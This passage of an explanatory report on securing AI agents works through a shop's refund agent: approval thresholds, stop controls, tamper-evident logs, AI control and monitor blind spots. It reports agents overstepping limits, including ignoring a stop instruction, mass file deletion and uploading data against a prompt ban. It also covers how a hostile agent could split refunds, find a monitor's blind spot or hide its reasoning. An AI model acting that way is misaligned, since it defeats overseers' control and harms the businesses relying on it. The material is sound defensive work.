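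This plan should produce fewer prompts, but it replaces an exact rule with a judgement. If the guard relies on the agent's report that a machine has stopped responding, an adversary can supply whatever evidence the guard requires. The guard should get that information directly from the monitoring system. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex, that let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask the user for approval only when an action would reach outside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each approval prompt show whether the user could undo the action, and ask for stronger confirmation if they couldn't.

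Simulations by Kodathala and colleagues suggest that asking for approval only at well-chosen points can protect as well as asking every time. Attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions when the system never asked, 35 per cent when it asked about everything, and 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The researchers had to assume how quickly approvers tire, so the order could change with real people. Most of the successful attacks under the selective policy used actions that no longer needed approval, so those actions have to be safe for some other reason.

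Reviewing a refund properly at the shop takes about three minutes, because the reviewer has to open the order record and the delivery history. Reviewing all 400 daily requests would take 20 hours, the work of two or three full-time staff, and most of that time would go to refunds that are plainly due. Reviewing the 20 or so requests a day for more than £50 takes one hour. The 40 unusual requests that the new design passes to staff could add as much as two hours, and the daily cap limits the loss on everything else.

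An agent could still split a large refund to stay under the threshold. For example, it could refund three £45 shirts on one order separately, paying out £135 without approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies what to show approvers when permitted actions add up to a forbidden result. The European payment rules deal with the same problem by counting earlier payments. A bank may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only while the total since the last authentication stays within €100 or the number of payments stays within five. The shop's service could likewise require approval once the refunds on any one order pass £50. Staff would then see slightly more than 20 requests a day.

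### What the approval guarantees

The shop can now write its guarantee for larger refunds:

Once refunds on an order reach £50 in total, no more money is refunded on that order unless a member of staff approves each further refund. Approval is also needed for a single refund that would take the total from below £50 to above it. This holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the payments service applies its hold and keeps a correct total, the approval page shows the stored request, and only administrators can register approvers' phones.

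This guarantee is architectural, because even a hostile agent can only request a large refund. It can't approve the refund, alter it after approval or collect it twice.

A person still has to judge whether the shop owes the refund. A tired reviewer can approve a refund that isn't due even when it is described truthfully, and a capable agent may try to persuade them to. Reviewers can judge better if they have the warehouse's record of the return and the customer's photographs, both from systems the agent can't edit.

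The shop can also limit how much it loses when staff approve refunds they shouldn't. The £15,000 cap covers only unattended refunds, so approved refunds need their own cap. If the 20 large refunds average £80, they total £1,600 on a normal day. A daily cap of £2,500 would leave room for busy days and would hold even if staff approved every request.

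## Stopping the agent and keeping records it cannot change

If the refund agent starts paying refunds nobody is owed, staff have to halt the agent and take away its authority to pay. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service holding a valid token, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

### Why neither is enough alone

Suppose the agent has put 100 refunds of £50 in a queue that the payments service will process at 6 p.m. At 5.30 p.m. a member of staff notices and shuts down the agent's virtual machine. The queue is on another system, so the service still pays out £5,000 at 6 p.m. Revoking the agent's credential may not help either, because the service may have checked it only when it accepted the requests. To prevent the loss, the service has to check for a stop order just before it pays.

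*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case with all the usual signs of a successful stop: the controller receives an acknowledgement of its cancellation and revokes the token, and the local process exits. A remote worker then takes a message from a queue and completes the action. MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement doesn't show that the work has ended. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured the stop controls in agent frameworks. According to Zhu and Wang's summary, some subtasks kept running after they were cancelled and some actions ran again.

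Their remedy has two parts. The system first stops issuing new authority for the cancelled task. It then puts a fence at each service that could complete an effect, which makes the service refuse anything that relies on the old authority. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that only stopped new authority. Adding the fence blocked it. These were a few runs on simulated services, so they illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is. If a service can't confirm that its fence is in place, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

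Revocation can also be slow. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. An administrator can disable one early by removing its permissions, which AWS checks at every request, but the change may not take effect for a few minutes. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a broader method that rejects every credential issued for a role before a chosen time. Legitimate users of that role then have to get new ones.

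A faster design has the authorising system check a kill switch before every action, so that revocation takes effect at the agent's next request. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes such a switch and warns that the check must be quick because every request waits for it.

### Stops that don't need the agent's cooperation

Summer Yue's agent kept deleting mail after she told it to stop. A typed "stop" instruction is a dispositional control. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or circumvent. The table lists five such controls.

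| Stop | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the harness's loop | New model replies and tool calls | A command already running in the sandbox |
| End the virtual machine | All code in the sandbox | Jobs the agent started on other systems |
| Cut the sandbox's network | New requests to other systems | Damage to files inside the sandbox, and requests that other systems have accepted |
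| Refuse new credentials at the broker | Calls that need a new handle | Calls that use tokens already issued |
| Refuse actions at the affected system | Further actions there, including queued ones if the system checks again | Actions on other systems |

Each of these controls works whatever the model outputs, provided the agent cannot access it. An agent with administrator rights over the cloud account that hosts it could start a second virtual machine.

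All five also need a person or a program to act. A timer can make stopping the default instead. For example, the payments service could accept unattended refunds only while it holds a valid lease, a permission that expires after ten seconds. A separate program renews the lease every five seconds. If that program crashes or staff tell it to stop renewing, unattended refunds end within ten seconds. At £500 a second, the agent could pay out at most £5,000 in that time. In general, if the agent causes losses at rate r, somebody takes time d to notice, and the lease lasts time L, the loss is at most r × (d + L).

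This is a form of watchdog timer. Traditionally, the monitored program sends the renewal signal itself, so the timer can detect when the program has frozen. A hostile agent would keep sending the signal, so the renewals must come from a system the agent can't reach. That system might renew on a fixed schedule until staff intervene, or withhold renewal when a monitor raises an alarm. Either way, a fault in the renewal system also halts a healthy agent, so a very short lease will cause more unnecessary stops.

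### The order of steps in an incident

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. At the shop, the steps might go as follows:

1. Staff switch off unattended refunds at the payments service. This comes first because it works no matter what else is still running.
2. The broker stops issuing handles and cancels those the agent already has.
3. Staff halt the harness's loop and cut the sandbox's network. They copy the virtual machine's disk for investigators, then end the machine.
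4. They look for work the agent has passed to other systems, such as queued refunds and scheduled emails, and cancel it.
5. They compare the payments service's records with the bank's to find out who received money.
6. They correct the order records, replace any key the agent may have seen and fix the cause.
7. A named manager switches unattended refunds back on.

OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority that contains the problem, so that useful work can continue. The shop's first step follows this advice, because staff can still approve refunds by hand. OpenAI says automated responders should take only limited containment steps that people have approved in advance. It recommends rehearsing the response before giving agents broad autonomy. A rehearsal could reveal that the only person who can switch off refunds is on holiday.

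### Keeping the safety system separate

Process plants have long kept the equipment that runs the plant apart from the equipment that shuts it down. In a chemical works, a control system holds pressure and temperature near their targets, while a safety system closes valves or cuts power if they pass a limit. The international standard IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) sets rules for this separation. Unless the control system meets the standard, it must be independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system. After a shutdown, the plant normally stays in its safe state until a reset. Operators also normally need a manual stop, such as a push button, that doesn't depend on the safety system's computer.

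The standard also limits how much risk reduction a designer may attribute to the control system. An ordinary control system can count for less than a tenfold reduction, while even the lowest grade of safety function counts for between ten and a hundredfold. One reason for the limit is that the control system may itself cause the emergency. The same reasoning applies to an agent, because its good behaviour is least dependable when somebody needs to stop it.

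These rules come from the standard's first edition, which IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) has since updated. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognises the standard as good practice. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for detailed inspection wherever a safety system is the only protection, so even a well-built shutdown system shouldn't be the only safeguard.

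Separation tends to erode because sharing equipment is convenient. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes a range of designs, from fully separate systems to ones that run control and safety on the same computer. In intermediate designs, the two may share a network or an engineer's workstation. The association warns that cybersecurity risks grow with integration. A company makes a similar compromise if it runs an agent and its kill switch in one cloud account under one administrator's login. The risk is greater than in a plant because a hostile agent might search for weaknesses in its safety system, which a chemical process doesn't do.

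The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows what can happen without a separate safety system. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented unsafe settings. The company chose not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

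*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 had software faults related to those in the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented injuries. Nobody recognised these faults until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's years without accidents were therefore evidence about the safety of the whole machine, including its interlocks, but AECL reused some of its software in the Therac-25 without all of the hardware. A company could make the same mistake by removing an agent's limits because the agent has never caused harm while they were in place.

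AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that no programming errors remained. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. Leveson and Turner caution against blaming the accidents on software alone, since management and reporting also failed. But one of the eventual repairs was a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse, which protects the patient even if the software still has undiscovered errors.

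### When halting is dangerous

Stopping an agent can create new problems. If staff stop it after the payments service has paid a refund but before the agent's code has recorded it in the order database, the agent may pay the same refund again when restarted. The service can prevent this by accepting only one refund per item. In other settings, a system's safety may depend on the agent's work. If an agent controls the cooling in a server room, ending its virtual machine could let the servers overheat unless a simple thermostat takes over.

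The designer therefore has to decide in advance what state the system should be in after a stop. IEC requires plant designers to define the safe state for each safety function and how quickly the system must reach it. They must also identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once. The shop has a milder version of this problem. Passing one agent's doubtful cases to staff is safe, but stopping the agent altogether would leave staff with all 400 daily requests, or 20 hours of work. In a realistic safe state for the shop, the service pays no unattended refunds, the harness saves incoming messages and customers receive a notice about the delay.

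An attacker may also want to stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and gave an agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The stop control therefore has to verify who is using it. It should also only stop the agent, so that an impostor who gets past the check can delay its work but can't take over its authority.

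### How fast harm happens

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The figures come from the developer's Reddit post, which TechRadar covered in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and which has since been deleted. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the developer had told the agent to test its repairs on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links to folders of live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed those links and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. It told the developer about the mistake afterwards.

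That is an average of 468 live files a second. At that rate, a person who noticed after 30 seconds and stopped the agent at once would have lost about 14,000 files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommend rate limits that can interrupt long tasks.

The table shows how much the refund agent could pay out in one day before a stop takes effect. The first two loss columns are for a rate of ten £50 refunds a second. The last is for a payments service that allows only one unattended refund every ten seconds.

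| Time until the stop takes effect | No daily cap | £15,000 daily cap | Cap and rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | £2,500 | £2,500 | £50 |
| 30 seconds | £15,000 | £15,000 | £150 |
| 103 seconds | £51,500 | £15,000 | £550 |
| 5 minutes | £150,000 | £15,000 | £1,500 |
| 1 hour | £1,800,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 |

With the cap alone, a stop that takes longer than 30 seconds doesn't reduce that day's loss. It can still protect the next day's allowance and prevent other harm, such as leaks of customers' data. The rate limit gives staff 50 minutes to stop the agent before it reaches the cap. The limit would rarely delay honest customers, because it allows 8,640 refunds a day and the shop receives about 400 requests.

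### Records from outside the agent

After a stop, staff need to know what the agent did, but a hostile agent can write anything in its own log. A system can also misreport by accident. The Therac-25's dose sensors saturated during an overdose and gave a low reading. When users asked for a printed record to help diagnose faults, AECL replied that the machine didn't have enough memory.

The component that carries out an action is a better place to record it. The shop's payments service should log every request, including those it refuses, with the order, amount, card, approval and result. An entry that reads only "refund paid" doesn't show whether the right customer got the right amount. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

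Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example of how separate records settle a dispute. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation typed into its chat interface, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email reached an outside address. But the server that issues approvals has complete records for the period, and they contain no approval covering this email. The firm's policy requires an approval from that server, so this one email disproves the claim. With only the agent's log, an auditor might have accepted the confirmation as an approval.

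### A short hash chain

The shop can keep its log in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. An administrator or an attacker may still find a way to alter it, and a hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry gets a short code, like the digest of a refund awaiting approval, but this code depends on both the entry's contents and the code before it:

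hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here H is the hash function that computes the code, n is the entry's number and eₙ is its contents. Real systems such as the one in *aiAuthZ* (2026) use SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 code. The example below uses simpler arithmetic and leaves out the entry number. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the order number and the amount in pounds, and keeps the last three digits. The starting code is 100.

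| Entry | Order | Refund | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7730 | £45 | 100 × 7 + 7730 + 45 = 8475 | 475 |
| 2 | 7731 | £50 | 475 × 7 + 7731 + 50 = 11,106 | 106 |
| 3 | 7745 | £20 | 106 × 7 + 7745 + 20 = 8507 | 507 |

If somebody changes the second refund from £50 to £5, its code should be 061, which doesn't match the 106 in the log. If they also change that code to 061, the third entry's code will be wrong, because it should now be 192 instead of 507.

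Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every code and produce a consistent chain ending in 192. Detecting this requires comparing 192 with a copy of the original final code, 507, kept somewhere else. If the shop sent its latest code to its accountants every hour, an attacker could rewrite at most the last hour's entries without detection.

This technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies it to records of agents' work and traces it to Haber and Stornetta's research on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses a related structure across the internet.

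Permanent logs can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. The system in *aiAuthZ* stores sensitive content separately in encrypted form and computes its chain from digests of that content, so it can later erase the content without breaking the chain.

### What the log can prove

If the chain matches the outside copy, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries that the copy covers. The match doesn't show that the entries were true or that the log contains everything that happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another such system, excludes completeness from its goals.

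Checking whether a log is complete requires a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. If the payments service logged 112 refunds on a day when the bank recorded 115, three are missing from the service's log. Comparing the two records would not reveal an action that bypassed both.

Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim such as "Staff approved every refund above £50." The claim is contradicted if there is one proven exception, even if other records are missing. It is supported only if evidence shows that the records cover every such refund and that each was approved. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records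 would settle a particular claim.

### Recovering afterwards

The developer who lost 48,218 files had been using Git, which normally keeps earlier versions, but the agent also deleted Git's stored copies. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. A backup that the agent can delete protects against some mistakes, but a single accident can destroy both the backup and the original.

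The shop should therefore back up its order database under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't obtain. The program that makes the backups should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones. Staff also need to practise restoring the database from backups. With nightly backups, the shop could still lose up to a day of order records, although it could rebuild the refund records from the payments service's log.

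Delayed deletion gives staff time to reverse a mistake, as Railway's 48-hour period does for customers like PocketOS. It only helps if somebody notices in time and the agent can't shorten the delay. An agent that quietly altered a few records a day would be harder to recover from, because each new backup would include the errors, so the shop should keep some older backups.

Some effects can't be undone. The shop can't reliably recover a refund once the money has reached a customer's card, but it can delay the payment. If the payments service held each unattended refund for an hour, staff who noticed a problem within that hour could cancel the whole £15,000, and few customers would mind the wait. A similar delay on outgoing emails would let staff withdraw a message containing somebody else's address. Once a customer has read that message, the shop can only notify the person whose address it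 disclosed.

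## Using other models as monitors

If the refund agent refunds the undamaged £45 coat instead of the damaged £12 scarf, the payments service still pays, because the item, the amount and the card all match the order. Anyone who read the customer's message would see the mistake, but staff don't have time to read 400 messages a day. A second language model could compare every message with the proposed refund and flag any mismatch.

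Engineers call such a model a monitor. Unlike Schneider's monitors, which apply an exact rule, it makes a judgement. Microsoft cites Claude Code's auto mode and Meta's guardrails as systems that classify each action before letting it run unattended. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, describes the typical arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the second model writes while planning them.

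### What AI control asks

AI control is the study of how much safety people can get from a model that is trying to subvert their safeguards. Alignment researchers try to produce models that have no such aim, but their efforts could fail without anyone noticing, so control researchers judge safeguards by how well they would hold up in that case. This doesn't require them to believe that current models are hostile.

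Like AI control, the substitution test assumes the agent may be hostile, but it requires a property to hold for every possible output. AI control also accepts weaker claims, such as that the monitor would probably catch a hostile agent before it did serious harm. Whether that claim is true depends on how well the agent can hide what it is doing, whether the monitor reports what it finds, and whether anyone has time to act on an alarm.

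Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers who treat agents as potential adversaries should treat everything an agent writes, including its reasoning, as untrusted input. They should also protect the tools that record and display this text as security-critical infrastructure. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at concealment, since recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning traces and logs.

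### Where monitors fit in a safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight claims. Some are about the models themselves, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others are about what happens if a model is misaligned anyway. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervades a model's behaviour. Anthropic is therefore less confident in its safeguards in the case that matters most to control researchers, although it considers severe misalignment of that kind very unlikely.

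Outside evaluators have begun to examine such arguments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training.

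They also judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument rather than testing the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. The reviewers agreed because of what models can't yet do, and that reason matters more to a designer than the agreement itself, because the argument gets weaker with each better model and has to be made again.

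### Coverage and judgement

A monitored system depends on two separate claims. The first, coverage, is that every action goes through the monitor before it takes effect. The second, judgement, is that the monitor approves the right actions and objects to the wrong ones.

Coverage can be an architectural guarantee. The shop might write:

Whatever the agent outputs, the payments service will not pay an unattended refund without the monitor's approval, provided that three conditions are met: the service applies its hold, the agent cannot alter the monitor, and only the monitor can issue approvals in its name.

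If the monitor doesn't respond, the service has to refuse the request. Otherwise, an agent could get refunds through by crashing or overloading the monitor. The monitor also has to see the request that the service has stored, for the same reasons a human approver does.

Any claim about how reliable a monitor's judgement is must be statistical, because it depends on what the monitor can detect and whether it tends to report what it detects. A designer can apply the substitution test to the monitor as well as the agent by supposing that an adversary writes the monitor's verdicts. Coverage still holds, because every refund waits for an approval, but the approvals are worthless and only the limits in the payments service constrain refunds.

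It is difficult to make checks cover every action an agent can take. Microsoft's cloud-repair agent wrongly shut down a virtual machine through a path that the approval policy never intercepted. Microsoft later closed another gap that let the agent perform a blocked action through a different tool. Its first design also ran the checks on the same machine as the agent's code, where the agent could inspect, change or disable them. Microsoft therefore moved its policy system outside the agent's virtual machine.

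*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, could read the system's code and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They concentrated on what share of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They found several new vulnerabilities.

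The exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI was already expanding it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has since told METR that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this claim.

After the incidents in its cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. This is useful for finding problems, but monitoring most uses can't support a guarantee about every action.

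### Why one error rate is not enough

A monitor's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI study in which a retired monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent of harmful actions in standard tests, and up to 23 per cent in harder tests where the researchers changed the attacks. The study used a single agent on 30 tasks, so its figures don't carry over to other deployments.

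How well monitoring works also depends on the agent being monitored. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a particular AI system doing something wrong. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible while testing frontier models before release. They concluded in December that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

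Models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

AISI also found that when a monitor could see only a model's actions, recent models evaded it more often than earlier models had. The researchers had told the models to try, so this is evidence of ability but doesn't show how often a model would do it unprompted. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new, and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

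An organization that has measured its monitor's performance would have to measure it again after changing the agent's model, even if the monitor stayed the same.

### The refund numbers

Suppose the shop's monitor catches 95 per cent of wrongful refunds before the money leaves, and the harness halts the agent at the first catch. The first wrongful refund gets through 5 per cent of the time. If misses are independent, the first two both get through 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05²), and the first three all get through 0.0125 per cent of the time.

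Adding up these chances gives the average number of wrongful refunds that the service pays before the halt:

0.05 + 0.05² + 0.05³ + … = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

At £50 each, that is an average loss of £2.63. The agent would need 300 misses in a row to reach the daily cap, and the chance of that is too small to matter.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are independent, but a monitor that misjudges one case will often misjudge similar cases in the same way. Suppose it clears every refund where the customer says a parcel never arrived and the courier's record is missing. If such cases make up 5 per cent of the wrongful refunds in the test set and the monitor catches all the others, it scores 95 per cent. But an agent that makes only this kind of wrongful refund can make 300 a day, the payments service's limit, without ever triggering an alarm.

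The table shows the average daily loss from an agent that makes wrongful £50 refunds as fast as it can. The monitor scores 95 per cent in every row.

| How the monitor's misses occur | What the agent does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Continues until the first alarm | £2.63 |
| Always on the same kind of refund | Picks a kind at random and keeps to it | £750 |
| Always on the same kind of refund | Keeps to the kind the monitor misses | £15,000 |

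The £750 is the expected loss from a 5 per cent chance of losing £15,000. A merely faulty agent might belong in that row if its fault happens to match the blind spot. A hostile agent that had found the blind spot would belong in the last row.

Adding a second monitor helps only if it has different blind spots. Two monitors that each miss 5 per cent independently would both miss a given refund 0.25 per cent of the time. If both use the same underlying model, the figure could stay close to 5 per cent. A monitor that shares a model with the agent has a similar problem, since a misunderstanding that leads the agent to propose a refund may also lead the monitor to approve it. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which has the same limitation. The review can find errors, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

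False alarms also cause problems. If the monitor wrongly objects to 1 per cent of legitimate refunds, 400 requests a day produce about four false alarms. At three minutes each, staff can check them in 12 minutes. But if every alarm halts the agent, the shop will have at least one needless halt on 98 per cent of days (1 − 0.99^400).

Most alarms would also be false. Suppose the agent makes two honest mistakes a day. The monitor catches 1.9 of them on average and raises four false alarms, so about a third of its alarms are genuine. Staff who find nothing wrong two times out of three may start clearing alarms without looking, as people do with permission prompts.

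As a compromise, the shop could hold the refund at each alarm but halt the agent only when staff confirm a problem or three alarms are waiting for review. This would cause far fewer needless halts. If misses are independent, though, a fast hostile agent would get an average of £7.89 through before the third alarm, three times as much as if the first alarm halted it. The rule doesn't help with blind spots, where the monitor raises no alarm.

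### Alarms that come too late

These figures assume the monitor rules on each refund before the service pays it. Many monitors work asynchronously, reviewing an agent's records after it has acted. Anthropic lists asynchronous monitoring separately from blocking interventions, such as sandboxes and classifiers that can stop an action.

Rein links to an OpenAI report of a case in which the company's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. This is fast by the standards of most security teams and may have been fast enough for that incident.

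An alarm that takes 15 minutes would be too slow for the shop, where a fast agent reaches the daily cap in 30 seconds. Even if the agent were limited to one unattended refund every ten seconds, it could pay out £4,500 before the alarm. If each payment were held for an hour, the shop would lose nothing as long as staff cancelled the waiting refunds when they began their review, at 18 minutes. If they waited until the run ended, every refund would already have gone out, and the shop would lose the full £15,000.

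### Advisory and enforced checks

OpenAI warns against relying on advisory checks alone because they work differently from enforced controls. A policy can enforce a payment threshold or block an unapproved destination, while a review model can flag ambiguity and recommend that a person decide.

The payments service enforces the shop monitor's verdicts with a mandatory hold, which makes them binding but no more accurate. The monitor should therefore count as advisory for any effect that must never happen.

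An exact rule, where one is available, is usually a better choice than a monitor. Microsoft's agent once had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed it. A monitor might have flagged the upload because a screenshot could contain customer data, or it might have approved the upload as a sensible way to finish the task. Microsoft instead blocked all outgoing connections by default, so the upload now fails even if the agent attempts it.

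Other unwanted actions break no rule. OpenAI's invoice agent made an unwanted renewal that broke no limit on vendor or amount, so detecting it means comparing the action with what the task meant. The refunded coat is a similar case. If a person can't review every action, a model is the only reviewer available.

AISI now combines access controls with monitoring in its own work. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it promised changes before resuming its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has made those changes by tightening the agents' internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of the tests. The internet controls limit what an agent can reach if the monitor misses something,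 and the monitor can catch misuse of the access that remains.

The refund agent needs the same combination. Suppose a tenth of what it pays out is undeserved, which costs the shop £438,000 a year. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of that by value would reduce the loss to £21,900, as long as the wrongful refunds resembled the ones in its tests. That is a good reason to run the monitor, but not to raise the £15,000 cap, because the cap limits the loss when the wrongful refunds don't resemble those in the tests.

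## Testing whether a guarantee holds

The refund cap protects the shop only if it works, so somebody has to test it. Running the agent on realistic requests and watching for forbidden effects is a good way to find faults, but no number of clean runs can prove an architectural guarantee.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the shop gives the agent 1,000 test requests and finds no reply that contains another customer's data. Let p be the chance of such a leak on each request. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent. At 400 requests a day, the shop could still average about 1.2 leaks a day.

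For n runs without an event, the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. The shop would need about 438,000 clean runs, or three years' worth of requests, to bring its bound down to one leak a year.

Even then, the bound applies only if deployment resembles the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why it may not. Test suites can miss many real uses, they often consist of unusually hard or artificial prompts, and models sometimes recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

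Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. For misbehaviours whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from difficult prompts. Most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for one misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. At the shop's 146,000 requests a year, the forecast rate would mean two or three incidents, and the measured rate would mean 51.

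A hostile agent could also behave perfectly in every test and misbehave only once it has access to the real payments service. An architectural guarantee therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on what the model chooses to do.

### Replacing the model with a test program

The substitution test is a thought experiment, but engineers can carry out much of it. They remove the model and connect a program that can send any request the interface accepts. For the refund cap, the procedure might be:

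1. Engineers copy the payments service, with its real code and settings, and connect the copy to a simulated bank.
2. The test program sends ordinary refunds, amounts on either side of £50, repeated requests, simultaneous requests and requests just before and after midnight. It also sends values that make no sense, such as negative amounts.
3. After each request, a separate checker adds up what the simulated bank has paid that day. It ignores the service's own running total, which may be wrong.
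4. Engineers remove the cap from a second copy and repeat the tests. If the checker reports no violation there, the tests are too weak.

Testing negative amounts could expose a fault. Suppose the total stands at £15,000 and the program requests a refund of −£5,000. A service that doesn't check that amounts are above zero might lower its total to £10,000 even though the bank rejects the request. The agent could then make another 100 refunds of £50. The earlier proof of the cap doesn't apply to such a service because it assumed that every amount was above zero.

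*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' tools. It treats every correctly formatted input as potentially hostile, because an attacker can get the harness to run a tool call just by asking the model to repeat text formatted as one. This attack worked on all six agent frameworks tested.

One testing system uses a language model to choose suitable checks and starting inputs. Ordinary software then varies the inputs for 60 seconds per tool and records which files the tool opens, which commands it runs and which addresses it contacts. These records are needed because a tool can violate its restrictions without crashing. For example, a tool that should read only one folder might accept a path to the operating system's password file, return the contents and report success.

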